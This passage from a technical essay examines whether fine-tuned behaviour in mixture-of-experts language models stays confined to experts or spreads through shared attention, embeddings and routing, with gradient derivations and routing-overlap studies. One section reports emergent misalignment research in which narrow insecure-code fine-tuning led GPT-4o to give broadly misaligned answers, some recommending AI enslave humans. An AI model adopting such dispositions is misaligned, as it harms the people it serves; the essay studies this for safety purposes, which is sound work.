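# Shared attention and residual pathways as routes around expert isolation in mixture-of-experts models

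## What a mixture-of-experts model divides and what every token shares

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that uses only part of its parameters for each piece of input. In language models, this applies to the transformer's feed-forward block, which processes each token (a word or a fragment of one) on its own. An ordinary, or dense, transformer has one such block in every layer. A mixture-of-experts transformer has several side by side, called experts, and a small learned layer, called the router, that scores the experts for each token and selects the top few. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* that designers split the feed-forward blocks because they demand more and more computation as a model grows, and that in PaLM, a dense model from Google, these blocks held 90% of the 540 billion parameters. The split lets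 a model have a very large number of parameters while using only a small fraction of them for each token.

Every token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through the same embeddings and attention layers, whichever experts process it. All experts also add their outputs to the residual stream, a running vector from which later layers take their input. A tendency that the model acquires in one domain could therefore be stored in these shared parts, or pass through them from one expert to the rest of the model. So a developer might be wrong to expect expert isolation, in which further training on one narrow task changes only the experts that handle it and leaves the model's outputs unchanged for inputs that use other experts.

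### One token through one layer

The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 24 layers, a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token, and 32 experts in each layer, of which the router selects 4 per token (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Other models follow the same steps with different sizes.

The model starts by looking up the token $w_t$ at position $t$ in an embedding table $E$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

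$$x_t = E[w_t]$$

This vector is the start of the residual stream. Attention comes next, and it is the only step in the layer at which positions exchange information. The layer first normalises the vector, that is, rescales it to a standard size (a bar marks the normalised version). Each attention head then multiplies it by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at an earlier position $s$ decides how much of the value at $s$ the head brings over:

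$$a_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_{s \le t}\left(\frac{(W_Q \bar{x}_t)\cdot(W_K \bar{x}_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the size of the head, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. (The formula leaves out position information and a learned bias that allows a head in gpt-oss to attend to nothing.) An output matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted average back to the size of the stream, and the layer adds the results of all heads $h$ to what was there before:

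$$u_t = x_t + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}^h \, W_V^h \bar{x}_s$$

In gpt-oss-20b, each layer has 64 query heads. Half of the layers attend to a preceding window of 128 tokens, and the other half attend to all the preceding text.

Now the router computes one score per expert, by a single matrix multiplication:

$$z_t = W_R \, \bar{u}_t$$

It keeps the set $S_t$ of the $k$ highest scores (top-k selection, here with $k = 4$) and turns those scores into weights:

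$$g_{ti} = \frac{e^{z_{ti}}}{\sum_{j \in S_t} e^{z_{tj}}} \;\text{ if } i \in S_t, \qquad g_{ti} = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Each selected expert is a feed-forward block with three matrices of its own, in a form known as SwiGLU:

$$F_i(\bar{u}) = W_i^{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{swish}(W_i^{\text{gate}}\bar{u}) \odot W_i^{\text{up}}\bar{u}\right)$$

where swish is a smooth non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer ends by adding the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs to the stream:

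$$x'_t = u_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} g_{ti}\, F_i(\bar{u}_t)$$

The next layer repeats these steps on $x'_t$ with its own weights. After the last layer, an output head turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B uses layers of this form, with 8 experts and $k = 2$ (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024).

### Divided weights, shared weights and the stream between them

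In these formulas, only the matrices inside $F_i$ belong to particular experts. The embedding table, the attention matrices, the normalisation parameters and the output head are shared weights, meaning that every token uses them. Each token uses only its own row of the embedding table, but that row is the same whichever experts come later. The router also processes every token, but it should have a separate name because it selects the experts. It is tiny, with 2,880 × 32 numbers per layer, or 2.2 million in all of gpt-oss-20b.

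The residual stream is on neither list because it has no weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and each layer reads from that sum and adds its result to it. The paper studies mostly toy transformers with attention alone, but large models have the same additive structure. It also compares the stream's dimensions to memory, since whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. That memory lasts only while the model processes one text, and the model computes every vector afresh from its weights for the next. The residual stream therefore carries information but cannot store a disposition. Fine-tuning can change what flows through it only by changing weights somewhere in the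 model.

Researchers often find a behaviour "in" the residual stream, which makes it easy to confuse where the behaviour is visible with where it is stored. In some work, for instance, one direction in the stream's activations controls whether a model refuses a harmful request. The behaviour is visible in that direction, but it is the weights producing the vector and the weights responding to it that persist from one conversation to the next.

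Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), the paper behind the DeepSeek models' architecture, explains that tokens sent to different experts may need some of the same knowledge, so without shared experts, several experts end up learning it. In the notation of *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the first $K_s$ experts are always on and the router ranks only the others. For the question of isolation, shared experts belong with attention and the embeddings, since whatever fine-tuning puts in them acts on every input.

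Developers disagree on whether shared experts are worth having. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), from Tencent, compares different numbers of shared experts and reports that models without any tended to do worse, while more than one added little. Hunyuan-A13B has one shared expert and 64 routed experts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a design that drops the shared experts of the previous generation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to Qwen3's load balancing over large batches, which lets common abilities form within the routed experts. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B then brought back a shared expert, alongside 8 routed experts out of 256, according to the architecture table in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). Fine-tuning can affect common abilities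 under either design, because they sit either in a shared expert that every token uses or in routed experts that many kinds of input must use.

The size of the always-active block varies too. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B has a shared expert of width 2,112 and 128 routed experts of width 704, of which 8 are active, so the shared expert supplies 27% of the feed-forward width that a token uses. In Hunyuan-A13B, where all experts have the same width, the shared expert supplies one ninth.

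### How often two inputs share an expert

The router selects experts for each token at each layer, and nothing in the formulas ties an expert to a topic. Jiang and colleagues looked for such ties in Mixtral by counting how often each expert processed text from different sources at the first, a middle and the last layer. They were surprised to see no obvious pattern by topic. Mixtral used its experts in very similar proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a synthetic mathematics dataset differed a little. The patterns they did see were closer to syntax. For example, the indentation in code always went to the same experts.

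Strict isolation requires disjoint routing, where two kinds of input share no expert at any layer. Random routing would almost never produce this. If Mixtral's router chose at random, two tokens would share at least one expert in about 46% of cases at any given layer, and the probability of sharing none across all 32 layers would be around two in a billion. Using more, smaller experts barely reduces the overlap. With 8 selected out of 128, as in Qwen3, the random overlap per layer is still about 41%. Real routers do not choose at random, and models built for stronger specialisation may separate inputs better than Mixtral does. But disjoint routing between two domains, each with thousands of different tokens, would require very strong specialisation or deliberate design.

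### How large the shared part is

OpenAI publishes a parameter breakdown for both gpt-oss models. The breakdowns for Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B can be calculated from their published dimensions. Each Mixtral expert has three 4,096 × 14,336 matrices, or 176 million parameters, and each of the model's 32 layers has 8 experts. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B-A3B gives 29.9 billion parameters outside the embeddings and output head, which matches the figure in Qwen's model card.

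The table counts active parameters as OpenAI does, including the output head but not the embedding table, since a token uses only one row of it. "Shared" means attention, embeddings and the output head. The expert column includes the small router for gpt-oss, and the router is negligible for the other models.

| Model | Experts | Attention | Embeddings and output head | Shared, of all weights | Active per token | Shared, of active weights |
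|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.12B | 0.64B | 1.16B | 9% | 3.61B | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 114.71B | 0.96B | 1.16B | 2% | 5.13B | 30% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.1B | 1.34B | 0.26B | 3% | 12.7B | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.0B | 0.91B | 0.6B | 5% | 3.0B | 40% |

Experts hold almost all of gpt-oss-120b's weights, but nearly a third of the weights active for any one token are shared by every token. Adding experts widens the gap between the shared fraction of all weights and the shared fraction of active weights. From the 20b to the 120b model, the expert weights grow sixfold and the attention weights grow by half, yet the shared fraction of active weights hardly changes because each token still uses only four experts per layer. That fraction is lower in Mixtral because its few experts are very large and a quarter of them run for each token.

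These percentages measure capacity, which is an imperfect guide to influence. A small change in an attention matrix can matter more than a large change in an expert that few tokens use. Shared weights also take part in every training example, whereas an expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. Still, the table shows that the shared part is large enough to matter. In gpt-oss-20b it has 1.8 billion parameters, about as many as a complete small language model.

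### Fine-tuning, dispositions and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means updating the weights of an already trained model with additional training, usually on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A cheaper and very common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $m or n$. The attention output matrix in one layer of gpt-oss-20b has 11.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has about 112,000. Whoever sets up the training chooses which matrices get an adapter, and therefore which parts of the model can change. An adapter on an attention matrix acts on every token, while an adapter on an expert's matrix acts only on tokens the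 router sends to that expert.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact or an output format, but it can also produce a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as refusing, flattering or giving harmful advice. This became a safety problem with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to broad harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer was code with a security vulnerability and no comment on it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In some of these answers, it recommended that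 AI enslave humans.

The main control was a parallel dataset with secure code in the answers. Training on it did not lead to similar behaviour, so training on code is not in itself the cause. A second control kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for vulnerabilities, for example for a class. This did not lead to similar behaviour either. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent in the training data matters, not only the content of its answers. They also trained a third set of models to comply with harmful requests, and these models complied but did not show the broad misalignment.

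The measurement is limited because it rests on eight open-ended questions and because Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o itself as the judge, scoring answers for harm from 0 to 100 and filtering out incoherent ones. Still, the contrast with the controls is hard to explain away, and other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, in one line of work using a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

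The original result provides little evidence about the role of experts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights or architecture, so nobody outside the company can check which parameters the training changed. The open model in the same paper, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, is dense, so it has no experts that could have contained the change. Separate experiments are needed to test whether sparse models contain it any better. Misaligned answers became more frequent when the questions asked for output in the form of code, including in the dense model. Finding the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model would therefore not be enough to establish that code-like tokens activate the experts that learned the bad behaviour.

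### Three questions about the way around the experts

Fine-tuning may store a disposition outside the experts by changing the shared weights or the router so that they produce the behaviour. A disposition stored in attention, for instance, is present for every token whichever experts the router selects, so isolating the experts from one another does not contain it. An experimenter can test whether the shared weights store a disposition by training only those weights and seeing whether the behaviour appears, or by restoring the original shared weights after training and seeing whether it goes away.

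If fine-tuning changes only one expert, that expert's output can still propagate a disposition to the rest of the model, in the sense that later tokens can receive information from it through attention even if the router never sends them to it. The expert's output enters $x'_t$, and the next layer's keys and values at position $t$ depend on that vector. No weight outside the expert needs to change, but at least one token in the text must use the expert. Otherwise, the model computes exactly what it did before fine-tuning.

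Changes in the shared weights can alter which experts the router selects. The scores $z_t$ depend on $\bar{u}_t$, which depends on all the weights before it, so an update to attention in an early layer can change the selection in a later one, even if the router's own weights are frozen. This is called routing drift. It could send ordinary questions to an expert that learned a harmful behavior, or away from it, and the formulas alone don't determine which.

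Confinement means keeping a fine-tuned disposition from affecting how the model responds to inputs outside the domain of its training data. Experts could provide it only if the answer to all three questions were no, or if the effects were too small to change what the model does.

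## How a fine-tuning update is split between experts and shared weights

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. For each batch of training text, the training program calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss, a measure of the model's error on that text, would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Which weights store a disposition therefore depends first on which ones have nonzero gradients on the training data, and how large those gradients are.

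### Experts that no training token selects

An expert that the router never selects during training has a gradient of exactly zero. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, state this as a lemma, and the proof is short. Take expert $i$ in some layer, with weights $\theta_i$. The router scores the token before the expert acts, so $\theta_i$ enters the computation only through the term $g_{ti}F_i(\bar{u}_t)$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. By the chain rule,

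$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = \sum_t g_{ti}\left(\frac{\partial F_i(\bar{u}_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the whole text and $x'_t$ is the stream after the layer. If the router selects the expert at no position, every $g_{ti}$ is zero and so is the sum. One could replace the expert's weights with random numbers and the loss on that text would stay the same.

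This version differs slightly from the one Zheng and colleagues published. They count only each token's own loss, but attention carries an expert's output forward, so the loss on later tokens also contributes to the gradient. They also treat $g_{ti}$ as either 0 or 1, when in most models it is a fraction. The gradient for unselected experts is zero in both versions. For selected SwiGLU experts, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) show in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that the gradient includes the routing weight as a factor. Other things equal, an expert with an eighth of the routing weight gets an eighth of the gradient it would get at full weight.

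The router is a partial exception. Each expert has its own row in the router's matrix, and Ahrac and colleagues show that an unselected expert's row gets no gradient from the language-modelling loss. But many developers add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for sending too many tokens to a few experts, which gives every row a gradient on every token. Fine-tuning with this loss can therefore change how the router scores experts that were never selected during training.

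An expert's weights can change slightly even when their gradient is zero. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks all weights slightly at every step (weight decay) and keeps moving a weight for a while based on its past gradients (momentum). If an expert has never had a gradient, only the decay applies. With the learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ that Zheng and colleagues used and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink a weight by 0.2%. A LoRA adapter on such an expert does not change it at all, because the matrix $B$ normally starts at zero and stays there, which keeps the product $BA$ at zero.

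Rare selection is a much bigger problem for isolation. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which makes the step size nearly independent of the gradient's size. If the router selects an expert once, well into a long run, and never again, that one gradient moves the expert's weights about 32 times as far as one ordinary step moves a weight with a steady gradient, though the direction may be mostly noise. This figure assumes the standard averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999 and includes the momentum that follows. *Excitation* (2026), which proposes a different update rule for experts, criticises standard optimisers for treating all parameters alike, so that rarely selected experts get sporadic updates that depend on very few tokens.

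The lemma applies only if the router never selects the expert, which is a hard condition to meet. In a fine-tuning set of a million tokens, an expert that the router selects for one in 10,000 tokens still receives about 100.

### The effect of one training step on another input

The lemma is about which weights move, whereas confinement is about what the model does on other inputs. To connect them, let $x_A$ be a training text with loss $L_A$, and let $f_B$ be some output of the model on another text $x_B$, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_A$. To first order, meaning for a small enough step, the output on $x_B$ changes by

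$$\Delta f_B \approx -\eta\Big(\langle\nabla_{\text{shared}} f_B, \nabla_{\text{shared}} L_A\rangle + \langle\nabla_{\text{router}} f_B, \nabla_{\text{router}} L_A\rangle + \sum_i \langle\nabla_{\theta_i} f_B, \nabla_{\theta_i} L_A\rangle\Big)$$

Each pair of angle brackets is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Each group of parameters has its own inner product, and the sum over experts covers all layers.

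Under disjoint routing, every expert term vanishes. The lemma applies to $f_B$ as well as to a loss, so for any expert at least one of the two gradients is zero. The router term vanishes row by row for the same reason, provided that the routing weights depend only on the selected experts' scores and that training uses no load-balancing loss. (A router update can still tip a close decision on $x_B$ from one expert to another. That is a sudden switch, which a first-order formula cannot capture.)

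Nothing makes the shared term vanish. Consider a single shared matrix that multiplies a vector $h$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient of the matrix itself at one position is the outer product $\delta h^{\top}$, and the inner product of two such gradients simplifies to

$$\langle \delta_A h_A^{\top},\, \delta_B h_B^{\top}\rangle = (\delta_A\cdot\delta_B)(h_A\cdot h_B)$$

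For whole texts, we sum this over all pairs of positions. The update carries over to $x_B$ to the extent that the two inputs are similar at this point in the network and similar corrections would improve both outputs. It can also carry over with a negative sign, so that training on $x_A$ makes the behaviour less likely on $x_B$.

The shared term may not be small, because the vectors inside a language model are not random. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would be almost perpendicular. Ahrac and colleagues point out that a model's vectors are not centred on zero at a given layer, so their average over many tokens can be nonzero. Such a common component gives even unrelated tokens some similarity.

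Freezing the shared weights and the router removes both of their terms, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the result is then exact for any number of training steps. If training changes only certain experts and a text in another language uses none of them, the model's output for that text does not change. The embeddings are unchanged, so the first router gets the same input and selects the same experts, none of which has changed. That layer's output is therefore the same, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

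When routing is only nearly disjoint, the spillover into the other language can be bounded by a sum over all trained experts. Each expert's term is the product of how often the other language uses it, how far its weights have moved, and a constant for how sensitive it is. The bound assumes that the update does not alter the other language's routing, and nobody has measured the constants, so it cannot predict how much spillover will occur. It does show that the frequency of overlap is the quantity to examine.

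### A toy case

A model with two inputs and no layers is enough to see how the split works. Let the output be

$$y = s\cdot x + e\cdot x$$

where $s$ is a shared vector and $e$ belongs to whichever expert the input selects. All vectors start at zero. Train the model to output 1 on $x_A=(1,0)$, then test it on $x_B=(0.6,0.8)$, which selects a different expert. The two inputs have length 1 and a similarity (inner product) of 0.6. Any output on $x_B$ is spill, because the training never mentioned $x_B$ and its expert is still zero.

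With a squared-error loss, the gradients for the shared vector $s$ and for $x_A$'s expert both equal the current error times $x_A$, so plain gradient descent grows the two vectors at the same rate until together they produce the target output, at $(0.5,0)$ each. The spill, which is the output on $x_B$, is then $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. It rises to 0.6 if only the shared vector can change, because that vector must reach $(1,0)$ to supply the whole output, and it is 0 if the shared vector is frozen.

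So adding a trainable expert halves the spill here, even though nobody told the optimiser to keep the two inputs apart. But real models usually mix several experts, and this changes the split. Let $x_A$ use eight experts with a routing weight of 1/8 each, and $x_B$ eight others:

$$y = s\cdot x + \sum_{i=1}^{8}\tfrac{1}{8}\,e_i\cdot x$$

The routing weight now applies twice, first to each expert's gradient and then to its output. The smaller gradient makes an expert's vector grow only an eighth as fast as $s$. Each expert therefore contributes 1/64 as much as the shared vector, and all eight together contribute 1/8 as much. The shared vector accounts for $1/(1+1/8)$, or 89%, of the change, so the spill is $0.89\times0.6=0.53$, close to the 0.6 of a model with no trainable experts.

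The shared fraction is $1/(1+\sum_i g_i^2)$. If the experts are equally weighted, this is 67% for a model that uses two experts per token, such as Mixtral, and 80% for one that uses four, such as gpt-oss. Uneven weights raise the sum of squares, which shifts some of the change back to the experts.

Spreading the training data over many experts raises the shared fraction, much as mixing experts does. Suppose the router sends each of many training inputs close to $x_A$ to one of ten experts, dividing them evenly. The shared vector gets a gradient from every input and each expert from a tenth of them, so the shared fraction is 10/11, or 91%. In large models, the difference between how much data the shared weights and each expert see is far greater. *Where Should Optimizer State Live?* (2026) examines a model whose router selects 2 of 128 experts, so each expert sees only about one token in 64.

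All of these numbers are for plain gradient descent, which hardly anyone uses for language models. An Adam-like optimiser equalises step sizes, so with eight experts, each expert's vector grows as fast as the shared one despite its smaller gradient. The eight contributions of 1/8 then add up to as much as the shared contribution, so the shared fraction returns to about half and the spill returns to 0.3.

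That result depends on giving all parameters the same learning rate. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) keeps a single rate as its default after testing an expert learning rate that was a quarter of the main one. The lower rate did not improve validation loss. In the toy case, it would have raised the shared fraction to 80%.

The toy case is only an illustration. It is linear and starts from zero, its shared part and its experts are equally capable of producing the output, and the similarity of 0.6 is arbitrary and could equally have been 0.1 or 0.9. Based on this case, I expect the most spill from training shared weights alone, less from training both, and the least from training experts alone.

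The closest measured comparison only partly fits that order. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* trained LoRA adapters in three models, on mathematics and on sorting user requests by intent, then tested the models on two general benchmarks, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning and IFEval for instruction following. Adapters on attention alone lowered scores by 10.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 7.9 on IFEval. Adapters on the expert block alone lowered them by 3.3 and 3.6, and adapters on both lowered them by 1.8 and 1.0. The toy case predicts the large loss from attention alone, but it also predicts that the loss from adapting both would fall between the other two.

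Several factors complicate the comparison. The adapter on the expert block was a single branch that every token used, so it was not isolated in the lemma's sense. With rank-1 adapters on the matrices inside each expert instead, MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 points and IFEval fell by 1.4. In the combined setting, the attention adapters had half the rank they had alone. The learning rate for each setting was chosen by score on the training task, and a higher rate can cause more drift wherever the adapters are. A loss of general ability is also different from the spread of a disposition, although both require the update to affect inputs outside the training domain.

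### How separately languages are routed

Disjoint routing removes the expert terms, so it matters how close real models come to it. Languages are a favourable case for disjoint routing because they differ in almost all their tokens. Zheng and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same mathematics problems in ten languages and counted how often the router selected each of the model's 6,144 experts (128 in each of 48 layers). For each pair of languages, they then measured the Jaccard overlap between the two lists of the 128 most used experts, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either.

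The average overlap between high-resource languages such as English and low-resource ones such as Bengali was 0.18, well below the 0.74 for Spanish and French or the 0.95 for two halves of the same language's data. Zheng and colleagues call the high- and low-resource expert sets almost orthogonal and name the phenomenon language routing isolation. But an overlap of 0.18 means that the two sets share about 39 of their 128 experts, when chance would give fewer than three. The figure also counts only the most used experts, so it leaves out the occasional selections that the lemma does not permit.

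The overlap also varies with depth. Compared with English, it was:

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Average of nine languages | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Zheng and colleagues interpret this as language-specific processing of input and output in the first and last layers, with more language-neutral processing in between. The rise in the middle layers is clear for Swahili and Bengali but absent for Spanish. In their second model, Phi-3.5-MoE, the rise appeared on the mathematics problems but not, on average, on a question-answering set, and they note that other researchers did not find it in every model family. If the pattern holds, it would make confinement harder, because a tendency to give harmful advice presumably depends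 more on a text's meaning than on its language.

RISE uses the routing counts to choose which experts to train. For Bengali, it selected 128 experts (2% of the total), trained them on Bengali question answering and froze everything else. The Bengali score rose from 51.5 to 54.2 and the English score stayed at 24. On the mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, Bengali accuracy rose from 46% to 55% and Swahili accuracy fell by 1.5 points. An ordinary LoRA run raised Bengali accuracy to 65% but lowered Swahili accuracy by 7 points.

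Other results in the same tables count against reading this as expert isolation. Training 128 randomly chosen experts on Bengali left the mathematics average almost as intact, at 79.8% compared with 80.2% before training, so much of the preservation may come from changing so little of the model. Training on Indonesian improved Indonesian by 4.9 points and Swahili by 3.1, although the data contained no Swahili and all shared weights were frozen. When Zheng and colleagues removed the Bengali experts from the trained model, Bengali fell to 1 and English was unharmed, but Telugu fell from 60 to 8. The main training results are single runs without significance tests, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but the drop in Telugu is far too large to be explained that way.

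### How separately subjects are routed

Comparing different subjects within one language is closer to emergent misalignment, where training on code or medical advice affects answers about other things. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and compared which experts received the most routing weight in each for Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The average overlap between domains was about 0.87 in all three models. For Qwen3, which selects eight experts per layer, about seven of the top eight were the same.

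Wang and colleagues call the core of this group a Standing Committee. Its members rank near the top in more than 80% of the domains and have the best combination of high and stable rank. A committee has one to five members and receives between 14% and 70.5% of the routing weight, depending on the model and layer. The highest figure comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where two always-active shared experts meant for common knowledge did not prevent a committee from forming.

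Suppressing the committee in a single layer of that model lowered the fraction of correct answers from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12 in the layers the paper highlights. The paper does not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so it's unclear how much of the drop is specific to the committee.

If the finding is right, committee experts act much like shared weights during fine-tuning. Nearly every domain uses them, and they tend to receive a large share of the expert gradient because an expert's gradient scales with its routing weight. Even with attention and the embeddings frozen, fine-tuning on one domain could still affect others through these experts.

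The 0.87 is probably too high as a general figure. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end similarly whatever the subject. They repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the weight in the layers they report. Other studies also suggest that experts are only weakly separated by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared the parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and found that most experts' share of each source stayed close to the overall rate, much as Jiang and colleagues found for Mixtral.

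The figures of 0.18 and 0.87 for the same Qwen3 model conflict less than they appear to, because one compares languages over whole texts and the other compares English exam subjects at one token. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, help reconcile them by looking at individual neurons (the entries of an expert's intermediate vector). In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%, with about 6% expected by chance.

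Part of the sharing across domains came from ordinary tokens that occur in every domain, but the gap between domains largely persisted on those tokens. Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same kind of content shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, which is another reason not to generalise from exam results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts serve several domains but receive more tokens from the domains whose neurons they hold in unusually large numbers.

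This suggests that two domains can use the same expert during fine-tuning without fully sharing its updates. In the derivation by Ahrac and colleagues, the gradient for a neuron's row of $W_i^{\text{up}}$ includes the factor $\mathrm{swish}(W_i^{\text{gate}}\bar{u})$, the neuron's gate value, so the row hardly changes if the gate stays nearly closed on the training data. The contribution of $W_i^{\text{up}}$ to the expert terms in the first-order formula can then be small even where routing overlaps, though it is rarely zero because a SwiGLU gate almost never closes completely.

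## What experts can learn when the shared weights are frozen

The simplest way to keep fine-tuning from storing a disposition outside the experts is to train only the experts. If the developer freezes the shared weights and the router, everything the model learns is stored in the experts. Two domains can still use some of the same experts, and an expert's output can still influence later tokens. Freezing the other weights also limits fine-tuning to what the experts can learn on their own, which may be less than the developer wants to teach.

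### Training only the experts a task uses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, measured early on what is lost by freezing the shared weights, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Their method, expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), runs a small sample of task data through the model and scores each routed expert by either its average routing weight or how often the router selects it. In each layer, ESFT takes the highest-scoring experts until they account for 10% of the routing weight or 20% of the selections. It trains only those experts and freezes all other weights, though tokens can still go to any expert. Depending on the task, ESFT trained between 2 and 15 of the 66 experts per layer.

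They also trained other parts of the model for comparison. In the table, specialised ability is an average over mathematics, code, turning requests into structured commands, summarisation, legal prediction and translation from Cherokee. General ability is an average over seven benchmarks unrelated to the training.

| Weights trained | Parameters trained | Specialised ability | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
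| None | 0 | 33.8 | 62.4 |
| Task-relevant routed experts | 1.4B | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Shared experts | 0.45B | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| Shared experts, attention, embeddings and router | 1.3B | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| All of the above | 2.7B | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| Whole model | 15.7B | 51.0 | 58.8 |

In this comparison, freezing the shared weights only slightly reduced what the model learned. Training just the relevant experts gained 15.6 points on the specialised tasks, compared with 17.2 for training the whole model. It also lost only 0.9 points of general ability, compared with 3.6.

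In the fourth row, training the shared weights and the router while freezing every routed expert gave 49.0, almost the same as training the relevant experts. Either part of the model can therefore learn most of these tasks, so a good score after ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show where the learning happened. All these results come from one model, and differences of half a point are too small to interpret.

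Choosing the right experts made only a small difference on most benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues replaced the relevant experts with the same number of random ones, the average specialised score fell by 2.8 or 4.4 points, depending on the scoring rule. Most of that drop came from Cherokee translation, where the score fell by 13.5 or 20.4 points. On the other seven benchmarks, the average loss was only about 1.4 or 2.2 points.

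Different ESFT tasks also shared almost none of their six most used experts, whereas *The Illusion of Specialization* found an overlap of about 0.87 between exam subjects in the same model. This may be because the ESFT tasks, which include customer-service transcripts and Python code, differ in language and format as well as subject. Medical and financial advice, both in English, may not separate as cleanly.

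Results from newer models support the finding that experts can learn ordinary supervised tasks without help from attention. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, a single adapter on the expert block averaged 68.6% on the trained tasks, compared with 67.0% for adapters on both attention and experts and 61.7% for adapters on attention alone, at similar parameter budgets. Rank-1 adapters inside the individual experts did about as well as the single adapter, averaging 68.5%. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of adapter training by the AI company Thinking Machines, also found that attention-only adapters did worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

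### Frozen attention as a common interface

ESFT starts from a model whose experts were trained together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) used frozen shared weights so that experts could be trained separately. The aim was to let organisations such as hospitals contribute to a language model without handing over their data.

Training starts with a dense 7-billion-parameter model already trained on public text. Each data owner makes two copies of the model's feed-forward blocks, creating a mixture-of-experts model with two experts per layer. The owner freezes one copy, called the public expert, along with attention and the other inherited weights. Only the second copy, the private expert, and its row in the router are trained, using the owner's private data. Since every owner leaves the same weights unchanged, merging the results only requires putting the private experts next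 to the public one and stacking their router rows. The final model has eight experts in each layer, including the public one, and uses four per token.

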